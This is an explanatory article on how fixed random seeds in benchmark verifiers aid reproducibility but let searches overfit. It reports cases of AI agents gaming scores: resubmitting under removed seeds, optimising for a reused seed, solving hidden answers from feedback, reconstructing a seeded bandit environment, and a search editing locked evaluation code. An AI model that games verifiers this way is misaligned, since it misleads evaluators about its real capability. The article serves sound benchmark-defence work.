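# Fixed random seeds in benchmark verifiers: reproducible scores and overfitting to the seed

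## What is a verifier's random seed, and what does fixing it buy?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. In many benchmarks, a program called the verifier applies the rule. It takes a candidate, which is a proposed solution (such as a piece of code or a controller for a simulated robot), and returns a verdict or a score. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the simplest verifiers, which return only PASS or FAIL. They point out that a verifier has to accept every valid solution and reject everything else, whereas a solver needs only one valid solution.

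Few verifiers can check everything that matters, so many check only a sample. *KernelBench* (2025) tests how well language models write fast GPU kernels, the small programs that do arithmetic on graphics processors. Its verifier has to check whether a new kernel computes the same function as a reference version. No algorithm can decide that for every pair of programs, so the verifier runs both kernels on five sets of random inputs and compares the outputs.

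Those inputs come from a pseudo-random number generator, whose output looks random but is deterministic. The generator computes each number from its internal state, then updates that state, as Morris, White and Crowther (2017) explain in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*. The seed is the number that sets the starting state, so the same generator with the same seed always produces the same sequence. The seed is usually far smaller than the state it sets. The Mersenne Twister, a common generator, needs 624 integers and an index to describe its state, about two kilobytes, according to Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) in *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*.

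### Where the randomness enters

Sampled test inputs are the commonest case. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), which scores AI agents on speeding up numerical code, one seed settles both the sizes of the test arrays and the numbers in them, and the numbers come by turns from uniform, normal and lognormal distributions. (The benchmark also keeps its seeds secret.)

Other verifiers make randomised spot checks. Suppose a candidate claims that the matrix C is the product of A and B. The verifier can draw a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less computation than redoing the multiplication. The two always agree if the claim is right, but on any one draw they can also agree when it is wrong, with probability at most one half.

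For games and control tasks, the verifier plays simulated episodes, and the seed decides details such as the layout of a dungeon. *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's suite of 134 day-long tasks for AI agents, includes several of these. The verifiers that need the most compute carry out whole training runs. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for reward functions that help a reinforcement-learning agent learn, and scored each candidate by training agents on it six times, with three seeds on each of two tasks.

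### Measured score and true score

Write f(c, s) for the score that candidate c gets when the verifier runs on seed s. A verifier that uses k seeds, s₁ to s_k, reports the average, which is the candidate's measured score:

M(c) = [f(c, s₁) + f(c, s₂) + … + f(c, s_k)] / k

What a benchmark's users want to know is the true score, the expected value over all the seeds that the verifier could have drawn:

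T(c) = E[f(c, S)], with S a randomly drawn seed

If the candidate and the seeds are chosen independently, M(c) is an unbiased estimate of T(c). Its typical error, called the Monte Carlo standard error, is σ/√k, where σ is the standard deviation of the candidate's score across seeds. With σ = 10 points and 25 seeds, the measured score will usually be within two or three points of the true one. Morris and colleagues complain that few reports of simulation studies acknowledge that different random numbers would have given different results.

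The condition at the start of that paragraph matters because a search that keeps whatever scores well on s₁ to s_k produces candidates that depend heavily on those seeds. Seed overfitting occurs when a measured score exceeds the true score because somebody selected or tuned the candidate on the verifier's own seeds. You can check for it by freezing the candidate and scoring it on fresh seeds, drawn afterwards and never used in the search.

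For a verifier that only passes or fails, f is 1 or 0 and the true score is the chance of a pass. The false-pass rate, q, is the chance that a wrong candidate passes on one randomly drawn seed, which is at most one half in the matrix check above. The fresh-seed failure rate, p, is the chance that a particular frozen candidate fails on one fresh seed, so its true score is 1 − p.

The seed matters much more for some tasks than for others. *KernelBench* tested 100 generated kernels on five sets of random inputs and on a hundred. Fifty kernels passed every set in both tests. Nineteen returned wrong values on every set in both tests, and the other 31 had output of the wrong shape, crashed or did not compile. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others, so for that batch five sets gave the same pass/fail results as a hundred. But these were ordinary generated kernels. A search that runs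 for days against the same five sets might well find kernels that are wrong only on other inputs.

### Verifier seeds and solver seeds

A verifier seed determines what the verifier tests, while a solver seed drives the search for a solution or the submitted algorithm itself. Metoyer's study has both. One of its search methods, an evolutionary optimiser, ran on the solver seed 424242. The seeds of the training runs are verifier seeds, although they start a learning algorithm, because that algorithm is part of the scoring.

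The two differ completely in a puzzle called frb100-40. It is a graph of 4,000 vertices in 100 groups of 40, with an edge between every two vertices in the same group and nearly half a million more edges between groups. The task is to pick 100 vertices, no two of them joined. The public record had been 99 since 2014. In July 2026, Uğurlu ran 56 copies of a randomised local search, each with its own seed and a budget of about three days (*frb100-40 After Two Decades*, 2026). One copy found a full solution after 45 hours and almost 696 billion updates, and the other 55 found none.

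That run was lucky, but its result is still valid. Anyone can take the 100 vertices, scan all 572,774 edges and confirm that none has both ends in the set. Each group can supply at most one vertex, so no larger set exists. This verifier draws nothing at random, so it has no seed and the measured score is the true score.

Uğurlu replayed the winning run with the same seed and got byte-identical output. This shows that the run happened as described, but adds no evidence about how often the search method works. As the paper notes, "Independent stochastic replication would require new seeds." Uğurlu then ran the same solver, a simpler version and a rival program 56 times each with new seeds. None found a solution, so the 95% interval for each solver's success rate runs from zero to 6.4%.

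The same reasoning applies to verifier seeds, where there is no certificate. Rerunning a candidate on the verifier's old seed confirms the reported number but does not test the candidate on any other seed.

### Replays, bugs and shared draws

Confirming a reported score is still useful. Suppose a team reports a score of 71 and a rival gets 66 from the same submission. If the verifier draws new inputs on each run, the gap may come from fraud, a bug or just the change in inputs. If the seed is fixed and published, the rival can rerun the verifier with it and check whether the score is 71. Yin and colleagues include a similar check, which they call repeatability, in their audit of verifiers. A verifier must return the same decision when it is rerun on the same case from the same reset state.

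Debugging needs the same property. Morris and colleagues note that if one simulated dataset in a thousand makes a method crash, the researcher can restart the generator from its state at that point and reproduce the crash. Other people can rerun the whole study exactly, and can add a new method to the comparison years later on the same data. *RESOLVE* (2026), a system for validating GPU kernels, seeds its test inputs so that it can run a kernel several times on the same input. Any difference between the runs must then come from the kernel.

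Morris and colleagues advise setting the seed once, at the beginning, and storing the generator's state at the start of every repetition. They warn against recording the state after each single draw and starting each repetition from the next recorded state. If every repetition uses four numbers, the second repetition then reuses three of the four from the first. A verifier with this overlap would report k seeds while testing far fewer independent draws.

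The easiest benefit to quantify comes from giving all candidates the same draws. Some draws are harder than others, so if candidate A gets a hard dungeon and candidate B an easy one, part of the gap between their scores comes from the difference between the dungeons. Simulation researchers have long removed that part by running the systems they compare on the same random numbers, a technique called common random numbers. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), which discusses the technique for models of factories and call centres, describes its purpose as attributing observed differences to the systems rather than to fluctuations in the conditions.

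The arithmetic is short. Let X and Y be the scores of two candidates on one seed each. Then

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2 Cov(X, Y)

Suppose two candidates' scores each have a standard deviation of 10, and so a variance of 100. On separate seeds the scores are independent, so the variance of their difference is 200. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9 on a shared seed, their covariance is 0.9 × 10 × 10 = 90, and the variance of the difference falls to 200 − 2 × 90 = 20. Averaging over n seeds divides either variance by n, so a standard error of one point requires 200 runs of each candidate on separate seeds, or 20 runs of each on shared seeds. In general, when the two standard deviations are equal, sharing seeds multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the scores on a shared seed.

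Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations of around 0.9 between runs that shared a seed in an economic simulator with 100 households. Sharma trained a simulated government with and without a universal basic income on the same 22 seeds, under each of three objectives. Of the six correlations for output and wealth inequality, five were between 0.91 and 0.99 and one was 0.68. Under one objective, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a standard measure of inequality, by an estimated 0.039. Treating the 44 runs as unrelated gave a 95% interval for the change of −0.097 to +0.018, which leaves open whether inequality fell at all. Pairing them by seed narrowed the interval to −0.052 to −0.027, which excludes zero.

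Shared seeds don't always help this much. If the two scores are negatively correlated, the last term of the formula changes sign and pairing makes the comparison noisier, as Sharma notes. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* cites a textbook warning that the only way to learn whether the technique has helped is to repeat the runs without it. That seems too strict for benchmark scores, since we can estimate both variances and the covariance from the paired runs.

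In practice, a shared seed does not guarantee shared draws. In the frb100-40 experiments, the three solvers started from matching seeds but used up random numbers at different rates, so their draws soon diverged. A verifier avoids this problem if it generates all its test inputs before it runs the candidate. A verifier that runs a game may not avoid it, because two candidates that act differently can trigger random draws at different moments and end up in different dungeons.

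Pairing also makes only the estimated difference between candidates more precise. With 20 seeds and a standard deviation of 10 points, each candidate's own score still has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and an easy set of seeds raises every score on the leaderboard.

### A new draw for every submission

An alternative is to draw a new seed for each submission. No search can then fit the seed, and each score is an unbiased estimate of the true score, though it may be very noisy. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of one unchanged configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks graded by a language model. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two single runs of the same system will differ by 15 points or more about one time in twenty. Some of this spread comes from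 the verifier, since the grader writes new criteria for each task on every run. Fixing the verifier's draws would not remove the rest, because the agent under test also samples its actions.

Noise of that size helps a submitter who can try again and keep the best result. An agent working on the NetHack task in *EdgeBench*, where the candidate is a program that plays a dungeon game, worked this out and removed a fixed random seed because higher variance raised the chance of a favourable evaluation. It then submitted 311 times, with a best score of 1,501 and a mean of 484.

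Changes to the program over 311 submissions may explain part of that gap, but luck alone can raise the best score considerably. If a program's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and it is submitted 311 times unchanged, its best score will be about 79 on average. This upward bias in the highest score is called the winner's curse, and it grows with the number of submissions. The 311 real submissions were made during EdgeBench's development, when its builders were stress-testing the tasks. They revised or dropped the affected tasks before the official runs.

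It is unclear whether the agent removed a seed from the verifier or from its own program. EdgeBench runs its verifier in a separate container that agents cannot see or edit, so it was most likely the program's seed, or solver seed. Each submission got a new random draw either way, but the remedy depends on which seed it was. Fixing the verifier's seed makes resubmitting the same candidate pointless only if the candidate is also deterministic. If the candidate can use its own randomness, the submitter can keep resubmitting it in the hope of a better score, unless the verifier also sets the candidate's seed or limits the number of submissions.

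With both seeds fixed, the 311 identical submissions would all have received the same score. But a search can then fit that one fixed seed. Each reply from the verifier gives the search some information about the random draws (the amount, measured in bits, is called the reply's feedback bits), and when the draws never change, that information remains useful for later submissions.

### Same seed, different machine

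Everything so far has assumed that the same seed leads to the same score. This is usually true on one machine with one set of software, but often not elsewhere. *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between ordinary processors and GPUs, even with identical seeds. Researchers have relied on seeds more than this warrants. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, reviewed 85 language-processing articles that mentioned random seeds and found that 24 used a single fixed seed. Bethard classed this practice as risky, partly because it does not guarantee replication.

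The same seed can produce different random draws in different libraries. Bertrand and colleagues compared four Python libraries' versions of two generators, the Mersenne Twister and Philox, with the original algorithms. They copied over the complete internal state, so differences in how libraries interpret a seed should not have affected the results. Several versions matched, but the team could not make PyTorch's Philox reproduce the reference sequence. A verifier that moves to another library may therefore test different inputs under the same seed. Saving the generated inputs with the seed avoids this problem.

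More often, the random draws are the same but the results differ because of arithmetic. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum affects the answer. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes to 1. A GPU splits a long sum into pieces and adds them in parallel, and the split depends on the chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that a single device will typically repeat its results from run to run, but different designs need not use the same routine. *OPEN-1B* (2026) calls it determinism when one machine repeats its results, and reproducibility when different hardware produces results identical to the last bit.

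The differences can be large by the time they reach the output. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) generated images with six models, holding the prompt and seed fixed. Exact replays in the same setting matched to the last bit. But when Emu3.5 generated images in a batch with other requests, none of the 100 images matched the version generated alone, and many differed visibly. Changing the type of GPU had about as large an effect. For one model, HiDream-O1, batching did not change the images at two of the three precisions tested.

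The effect of a small numerical difference on a verifier depends on what happens after the draw. A kernel test that compares outputs within a tolerance will give the same verdict despite a difference in the last digit, unless the candidate is right at the edge of the tolerance. A long episode or a training run feeds each result into the next step, so small differences can grow. Metoyer's runs went to whatever type of processor the cloud provider assigned, and same-seed results were not identical across types. Metoyer therefore treated every final comparison as unpaired, giving up the saving that shared seeds can bring. That was perhaps more cautious than necessary, because pairing requires only that runs be correlated, not identical. Settling a dispute by replay requires closer agreement, so a benchmark has to publish the library versions, the hardware and the batch size along with the seed.

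## How does a search come to fit one seed?

When the verifier's seed never changes, every candidate in a search faces the same test. The search can fit that test in three increasingly direct ways. Selection keeps the candidates that happen to do well on the seed's random draws. Tuning adjusts a candidate's details to suit those draws. Inference means working out the seed or its draws and preparing answers for them. Selection and tuning happen in ordinary searches without any intent to cheat or even any thought about the seed.

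### Selecting lucky candidates

Suppose N candidates all have the same true score. Their measured scores still differ, because the seed's draws happen to suit some candidates better than others. Treat these errors as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each candidate's measured score is then right on average. The highest one is not, because the search picked it for being high. On average it exceeds the truth by

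σ × κ_N

where κ_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. No simple formula gives κ_N exactly, but numerical methods like those in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* put it at about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Averaging over k seeds divides the noise, and so the excess, by √k. With noise of 10 points per seed, the winner's curse comes to this:

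| Candidates tried | Excess in units of σ | Excess with 1 seed | Excess with 25 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 32 points | 6.5 points |

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, applied the same calculation to trading strategies tested on past prices. If an analyst tries ten worthless strategies on a year of data, the best one will, on average, have a Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk) of about 1.5, even though its expected future ratio is zero. They complain that analysts rarely report how many strategies they tried, so investors cannot judge how much of the result is luck. Readers of a leaderboard that lists only each team's best score cannot judge this either.

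A search can fit one seed even when the verifier is unbiased. In decision analysis, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than that estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Equally good candidates are the worst case for the size of the error. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, a pattern that survived when Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction to their simulated figures. A formula from Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, puts a number on it. If the candidates' true scores are themselves normally distributed, with standard deviation s, the winner's measured score exceeds its own true score by

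κ_N × σ² / √(σ² + s²)

When s equals σ, the measured score of the best of 1,000 candidates exceeds its true score by 2.3σ instead of 3.2σ. It is about 4.6σ above the average candidate's score, and half of that lead is real. Selecting on a noisy score therefore finds better candidates but overstates how much better they are.

An inflated score also doesn't necessarily mean that the search chose badly. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes the error in the winner's estimate from regret, the gap between the chosen option and the best one available. If all the candidates are equally good, regret is zero even if luck inflated the winner's score.

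A seed that produces an easy dungeon raises every candidate's score, so this luck doesn't help the search choose between them. Hu and Tang's model therefore splits each candidate's error into a shared part and an individual part, and only the individual part contributes to the winner's curse. If scores on a shared seed have a correlation of 0.9, the individual part has a standard deviation of √0.1 × σ, or about 0.32σ, and the excess for the best of 1,000 equally good candidates falls from 3.2σ to about 1.0σ.

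With a verifier that only passes or fails, the danger is that some wrong candidate gets through. If each wrong candidate has a false-pass rate of q, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one of K passes is

1 − (1 − q)^K

Even with a false-pass rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 300 wrong candidates passes is about 95% if their errors are unrelated (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If all 300 contain the same bug, they pass or fail together and the chance stays at 1%. Candidates in a real search often descend from one another, so the true chance will usually lie between those figures.

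### What the fixed seed adds to selection

If the verifier tests each of the 300 wrong candidates on a separate new seed, the chance that at least one passes is still 95%. But a candidate that passes on a new seed has a 99% chance of failing on the next one, whereas a candidate that passes on the fixed seed will pass every time the test is repeated.

*Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) compares two ways that searches guided by language models treat the incumbent, their current best candidate. Some rescore it alongside each challenger on a fresh sample of tasks, so a lucky lead soon disappears. Others keep the score it won with. That stored score can only rise, because a challenger must beat it to become the new incumbent. If the noise has no upper limit, the stored score keeps growing in a long search even after true quality has levelled off. A fixed seed makes every search behave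 the second way, because rescoring the incumbent returns the same number.

That may not make the search itself worse. Scoring both candidates takes two evaluations per step instead of one, and in Li's simulations the searches that stored their scores were ahead at every budget. In an exploratory run with a language model, they were not ahead within 400 evaluations, and the stored score overstated true quality by up to three times the gain from a larger sample of tasks.

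The search may also reject real improvements, because a later candidate without the incumbent's luck has to beat an inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. They tried drawing new test questions for every generation in only one setting, and the final gain did not rise, so it's unclear how much lock-in hurts the search in practice.

### Tuning a candidate's details

Tuning can fit a seed faster than selection because it collects lucky details one at a time, rather than needing one candidate to have many of them by chance. Suppose a program has 100 yes-or-no details that don't affect its true score. On the fixed seed, each detail adds or subtracts half a point, depending on its setting. Random settings mostly cancel out, giving a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of 1,000 random programs will score about 16 points too high. If we instead start from one program, flip the details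 one at a time and keep each flip that raises the score, then after 101 evaluations every detail adds half a point and the measured score is 50 points too high. On a fresh seed, the same settings would add or subtract points at random, so on average the 50-point excess would disappear.

Real details interact, so real searches won't climb so neatly. But the bias does not depend on the toy example, or on normal or independent errors. Let c range over all the candidates that a search could reach. Then, averaging over the choice of seeds,

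E[max M(c)] ≥ max E[M(c)] = max T(c)

The inequality holds because, on any set of seeds, the highest measured score is at least the measured score of the truly best candidate, and that candidate's measured score averages out to its true score. If the search finds the highest measured score, its result will therefore be, on average, at least as high as the best true score of any candidate. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses the same reasoning (Jensen's inequality) for decisions optimised on a fixed sample of data, and links the bias to the optimizer's curse and to overfitting in machine learning. The inequality only holds on average, so even a heavily tuned candidate may score below its true score on an unusually hard seed.

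Researchers who tune algorithms automatically have known about the problem for years. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, call it over-tuning to random seeds. In their field, a candidate is typically a set of parameters for a puzzle-solving program, and the program's seeds count as verifier seeds, like those of Metoyer's training runs. Eggensperger et al. note that many communities fix these seeds to make results reproducible. In the extreme case, somebody tunes the seed itself as another parameter.

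A search that edits code can tune many details of a program. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs in which language models repeatedly rewrote programs to raise a score. They sorted the edits into nine types, and the most common was changing numeric constants. One edit changed a single number, the cooling rate in a randomised search routine, and the score rose by 0.015.

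An edit like that can improve the method, or it can just send a seeded random routine down a different path that happens to end somewhere better. The task here was to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Since the verifier can measure the triangles, a placement found by luck is as good as any other. When the verifier only samples, a higher score could come from either a better method or a luckier path. Pelleriti and colleagues list overfitting to the evaluator as one possible source of a gain, and on some programming-contest problems they found candidates that improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones.

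### Working out the draws

A search can also fit a seed by inference, using knowledge of the test instead of trial and error. If a benchmark publishes its verifier with the seed in it, anyone can run the generator, list the test inputs and write a program that stores the right answers. Hiding the seed helps only if it is hard to guess, and programmers often choose 0 or 42. The candidate program also receives the test inputs when it runs. If it can write to a file or log that its author can read, it can save the inputs there, and a fixed seed will produce the same inputs in the next run.

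A verifier that returns only PASS or FAIL can still reveal information about its random numbers. If a program returns correct answers only when the first test number is above one half, the verdict shows which half of the range that number lies in, which is one bit of information. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and each ideal yes-or-no reply halves the number remaining, so 32 such replies would identify the seed. Replies in practice are less informative, but with a fixed seed the information adds up. Drawing a new seed for each submission prevents this only if the new seeds are unpredictable.

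A person or a capable AI agent has to decide deliberately to submit a probe like that, but an automated search can reach the test harness without any such decision. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a long search for rules about which parts of a language model's stored context to discard. At iteration 1,264, the search edited evaluation code that was supposed to be locked.

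### Why a randomised check needs independent draws

The matrix check described earlier, Freivalds' test, comes with a proof that a wrong answer fails at least half the time. A fixed seed removes the condition on which the proof rests. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], so that AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

and suppose a candidate returns C = [[19, 0], [43, 0]], which has the first column right and zeros in the second. The test compares A(Br) with Cr, and there are only four vectors r to consider:

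| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (0, 0) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (19, 43) | fail |

If the verifier draws r uniformly, this wrong answer fails half the time and has only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 independent draws. If the seed always produces (1, 0), the wrong answer passes every time.

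Let D = AB − C be the matrix of errors, so that C passes exactly when Dr is zero. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. For any fixed values of the other components of r, row i of Dr is a constant plus r_j times that entry, so it can be zero for r_j = 0 or for r_j = 1, but not for both. A wrong C therefore fails for at least half of all vectors r.

The last step requires r_j to be a fair coin toss after D is fixed. The guarantee covers every wrong C, but only if C does not depend on r. Once r is known, wrong answers that pass are easy to construct. With r fixed at (1, 0), the verifier checks only the first column, so the second can contain anything. For larger matrices, one known nonzero vector imposes n conditions on n² entries, so when n is 1,000, 999,000 of the million entries can be chosen freely.

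A search can fit the seed without anyone knowing r. Suppose the benchmark rewards speed. Computing both columns of the 2 × 2 product takes eight multiplications, and computing only the first takes four. A search that tries deleting pieces of code, and keeps any deletion that makes the program faster and still passes, will end up dropping the second column. This is tuning, but the search handles it the same way as any other optimisation.

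An old, fixed seed can still work. The vector (1, 1), chosen years ago, tests a matrix as well as a new draw would, provided that choice did not influence the matrix. This independence ends when the seed leaks or when the verifier's results start to shape the next candidate.

### What makes the effect larger, and what removes it

Noisy scores and few draws widen the gap. The excess from selection is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so 16 times as many draws should cut it to about a quarter. Hu and Tang saw a drop of roughly that size in loops that reused test questions rather than seeds. Final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

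A longer search increases the excess, though only slowly under pure selection. Bailey and colleagues note that κ_N stays below √(2 ln N), and going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the excess only from about 3.2σ to 4.9σ. Tuning can raise it much faster. In the example with 100 details, the excess grew by an average of half a point per evaluation until there was nothing left to tune.

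Detailed feedback speeds up both real improvement and overfitting to the seed. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models evolve programs, on 67 mathematical problems. In one, where the goal was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of touching pairs because it reflected small steps in the right direction. On a verifier with fixed draws, a smooth score would also reflect small steps towards fitting those draws. Examples of failures have a similar effect. In Hu and Tang's early runs, the language model received four failed questions from the selection set before each rewrite. This is a sensible way to help it improve, but it also brings information about those particular questions into the next candidate.

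How closely a search can fit one seed depends on what its candidates can express. A formula with two constants cannot store the answers to five large test inputs, but a program can hold them in a table and check which input it has received. Programs also tend to gain numeric constants during a search, and these can store such details. In the mathematical runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the median program finished with 1.7 times as many numeric constants as it started with.

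An exact check, like the scan of the edges in the frb100-40 puzzle, removes seed overfitting. For a matrix product, the verifier could compute AB in full and compare every entry, but this would give up the time that Freivalds' test saves. Georgiev and colleagues went further for one of their results and had another AI system write a formal proof that a computer could check line by line.

Removing randomness from a verifier is not enough to stop a search from exploiting it. AlphaEvolve's evaluators are deterministic programs, yet Georgiev and colleagues still encountered a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems require a condition to hold everywhere, for instance that a function is never negative, but some verifiers tested it only at a finite set of points. A function can dip below zero between those points, and if the dips raise the score, a search will tend to find them. A fixed grid of test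 points has no seed, but like a fixed seed, it leaves the same gaps untested on every run.

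## What has happened when optimisers were scored on fixed seeds?

The cleanest evidence comes from a 2017 study by Eggensperger and colleagues. To isolate over-tuning to seeds, they used a single problem and changed only the seeds. In most tuning experiments, the final test uses new problems as well as new seeds, so either could cause a drop in performance.

The task was to make a logical formula true by choosing a true-or-false value for each of its variables (the satisfiability problem, or SAT). The formula encoded a partly filled grid in which each symbol may appear only once in every row and column. The solver, Saps, repeatedly makes small, partly random changes to a trial solution, so the number of steps it needs depends on its seed. An automatic tuner called SMAC searched for the parameter settings that let Saps finish in the fewest steps. The team counted steps instead of seconds because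 step counts repeat exactly.

The team ran SMAC 10 times under each of four conditions. In three, SMAC scored every setting on the same 1, 10 or 100 seeds. In the fourth, it used its standard method, which varies the number of seeds and gives more to the settings that look best. The team then retested SMAC's recommended settings on 1,000 seeds that the searches had not used.

With one seed, SMAC improved quickly and reached the lowest cost of all on that seed, but the gain did not carry over to the 1,000 new ones. With 10 or 100 seeds, it improved more slowly, but its settings did better on the new seeds. The adaptive version improved quickly and did best on the new seeds. The paper plots these results as median cost curves, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

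This is the tuning route, with step counts as the only feedback. It makes sense that the adaptive version succeeded, because SMAC drops a poor setting after only a few runs and keeps a lucky one only if it stays ahead as more seeds are added.

The experiment covers one solver, one formula and one tuner. The ten repetitions make a fluke unlikely in that setting, and Hutter, Hoos and Stützle had run a similar experiment in 2007, using medians over the test seeds instead of means. Eggensperger and colleagues accept that fixing or even choosing a seed could help in one case, where people will always run the solver with that seed and have enough problems to check that it works in general. The seed is then in effect part of the program. They still advise against it, because they think the potential for misuse outweighs the benefit. They point out that test problems are often scarce, but anyone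 can draw as many seeds as they like, and a setting that fails on new seeds will probably fail on new problems too.

### A robot that could walk one course

AI agents have produced much larger gaps. In BipedalWalker, a program controls a simulated two-legged robot crossing randomly generated ground, and the Hardcore version adds obstacles. The robot earns about 300 points for reaching the far end and loses 100 for falling. While *EdgeBench* was being built, the verifier for this task at first used a single deterministic episode, so every submission was tested on the same ground. One run scored 301.5 on that episode but averaged about 12 over 100 local episodes.

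That gap is far too large to be noise in the average. If scores lie between roughly −100 and 300, their standard deviation is at most 200, so the standard error of a 100-episode average is at most 20 points. With the same limits, an average of 12 means that the robot reached the end in at most about three episodes in ten (0.28 × 300 − 0.72 × 100 = 12).

The average does not explain why the run did so well on the verifier's one episode. A controller that finishes a quarter of all courses could have finished this one by luck. *EdgeBench* describes how agents could instead infer the reused seed and deliberately optimise for it. In a second run, the agent took a small hand-coded controller and searched directly against the scoring formula. SMAC had tuned Saps in much the same way, but here the agent chose to do it.

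These were diagnostic runs from the same construction stage as the NetHack agent's 311 submissions, and 301.5 is not an official result for any model. ByteDance's team responded by scoring randomised control tasks on several hidden seeds.

An agent can also use repeated scores to work out fixed values other than the seed. In another task from the same stage, the goal was to predict fluid flow behind a cylinder, and the verifier reported the size of the error on each test case. Over more than 400 submissions, an agent treated those errors as equations and solved for the hidden answers. Its lookup table of those answers scored 1.000, compared with 0.165 for the best submission that modelled the physics.

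### Rebuilding the environment

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest case of the inference route. The task came from MLS-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents design machine-learning methods, and it called for a bandit policy. In a bandit problem, a policy repeatedly chooses between options, or arms, whose payoffs are unknown at the start, so even a good policy loses some reward while it learns which arm is best. A genuine policy scored about 0.4, but an agent's program scored a perfect 1.0 by reconstructing the seeded environment and picking the best arm in every round.

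The code looked like a good bandit algorithm and opened no private files, so a reviewer checking for forbidden file access would have found nothing. The score was a better clue, because a policy that has to learn the payoffs will almost never choose perfectly from the first round. Locking away the answer files is therefore not enough to protect a benchmark if a program can identify the seed.

This exploit may not always count as seed overfitting. One version had a particular seed written into it and would presumably fail on a new one. Another identified the seed as it ran, so it could do just as well on any other seed it could identify. Its true score would then be close to 1.0, like its score on the fixed seed, but neither would measure skill at bandit problems.

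Changing the seed does not always help, as a companion case shows. The task was to work out which variables in a dataset influence which others, and the program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. An agent that relied on this order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639. It could do the same with a new seed as long as the program kept listing causes first.

Shao and colleagues constructed both cases as adversarial probes and say they did not use them to estimate how common such exploits are. They found no misleading scores in their ordinary audit of 139 runs on MLS-Bench Lite.

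The audit includes a real run that exploited repetition. In CoreWars, small programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. The verifier played 100 deterministic rounds against one opponent at a time and let programs keep some memory between rounds. An agent wrote a program that alternated between two ready-made strategies in the early rounds, counted the wins and then stayed with the better one. Shao and colleagues judge that it would not generalise to a different opponent. That seems a little harsh, since trying two strategies and keeping the winner could work against many opponents. But the program depends on meeting the same opponent many times and keeping a record of earlier rounds, and the agent had tuned it against the exact command that the verifier ran.

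### Lucky training runs

Selection is harder to spot in any single case, because nothing in the winning candidate looks wrong. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of it in an otherwise successful search. The team was building probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect users asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve generated and scored about 2,500 probe designs, starting from a standard one. Each score came from training a probe and measuring its errors on validation data, so it depended partly on the training seed.

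The best validation error fell sharply early in the run. The team believe this drop came from "climbing randomness", because some seeds happen to do better on the particular mix of errors they scored. Performance improved less on test data than on validation data. To reduce the noise, they had the verifier run several seeds for each evaluation. They also tried simulating a simplified search, in which each new program had a random improvement and a random measurement error, to decide whether to spend more compute on reducing noise.

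Some of the improvement was real. In the main results, test error fell 28%, from 3.53% with the standard design to 2.87% with an early AlphaEvolve design and 2.53% with the final one. The paper also says that the search closed about half of the test-error gap between the baseline and perfect performance, but the search weighted the errors differently. The team trained each of these probe designs with 100 seeds and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. When they resampled those runs, AlphaEvolve's design beat the standard one more than 96% of the time, so the comparison doesn't rest on one lucky training run.

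It is less certain how much of the early drop was luck. The team deliberately made the test data a different kind from the validation data, so a design could score worse on it without having overfitted to the seed. Retraining the early winners with fresh seeds and scoring them on the same validation data would separate the effect of luck from the effect of the change in data.

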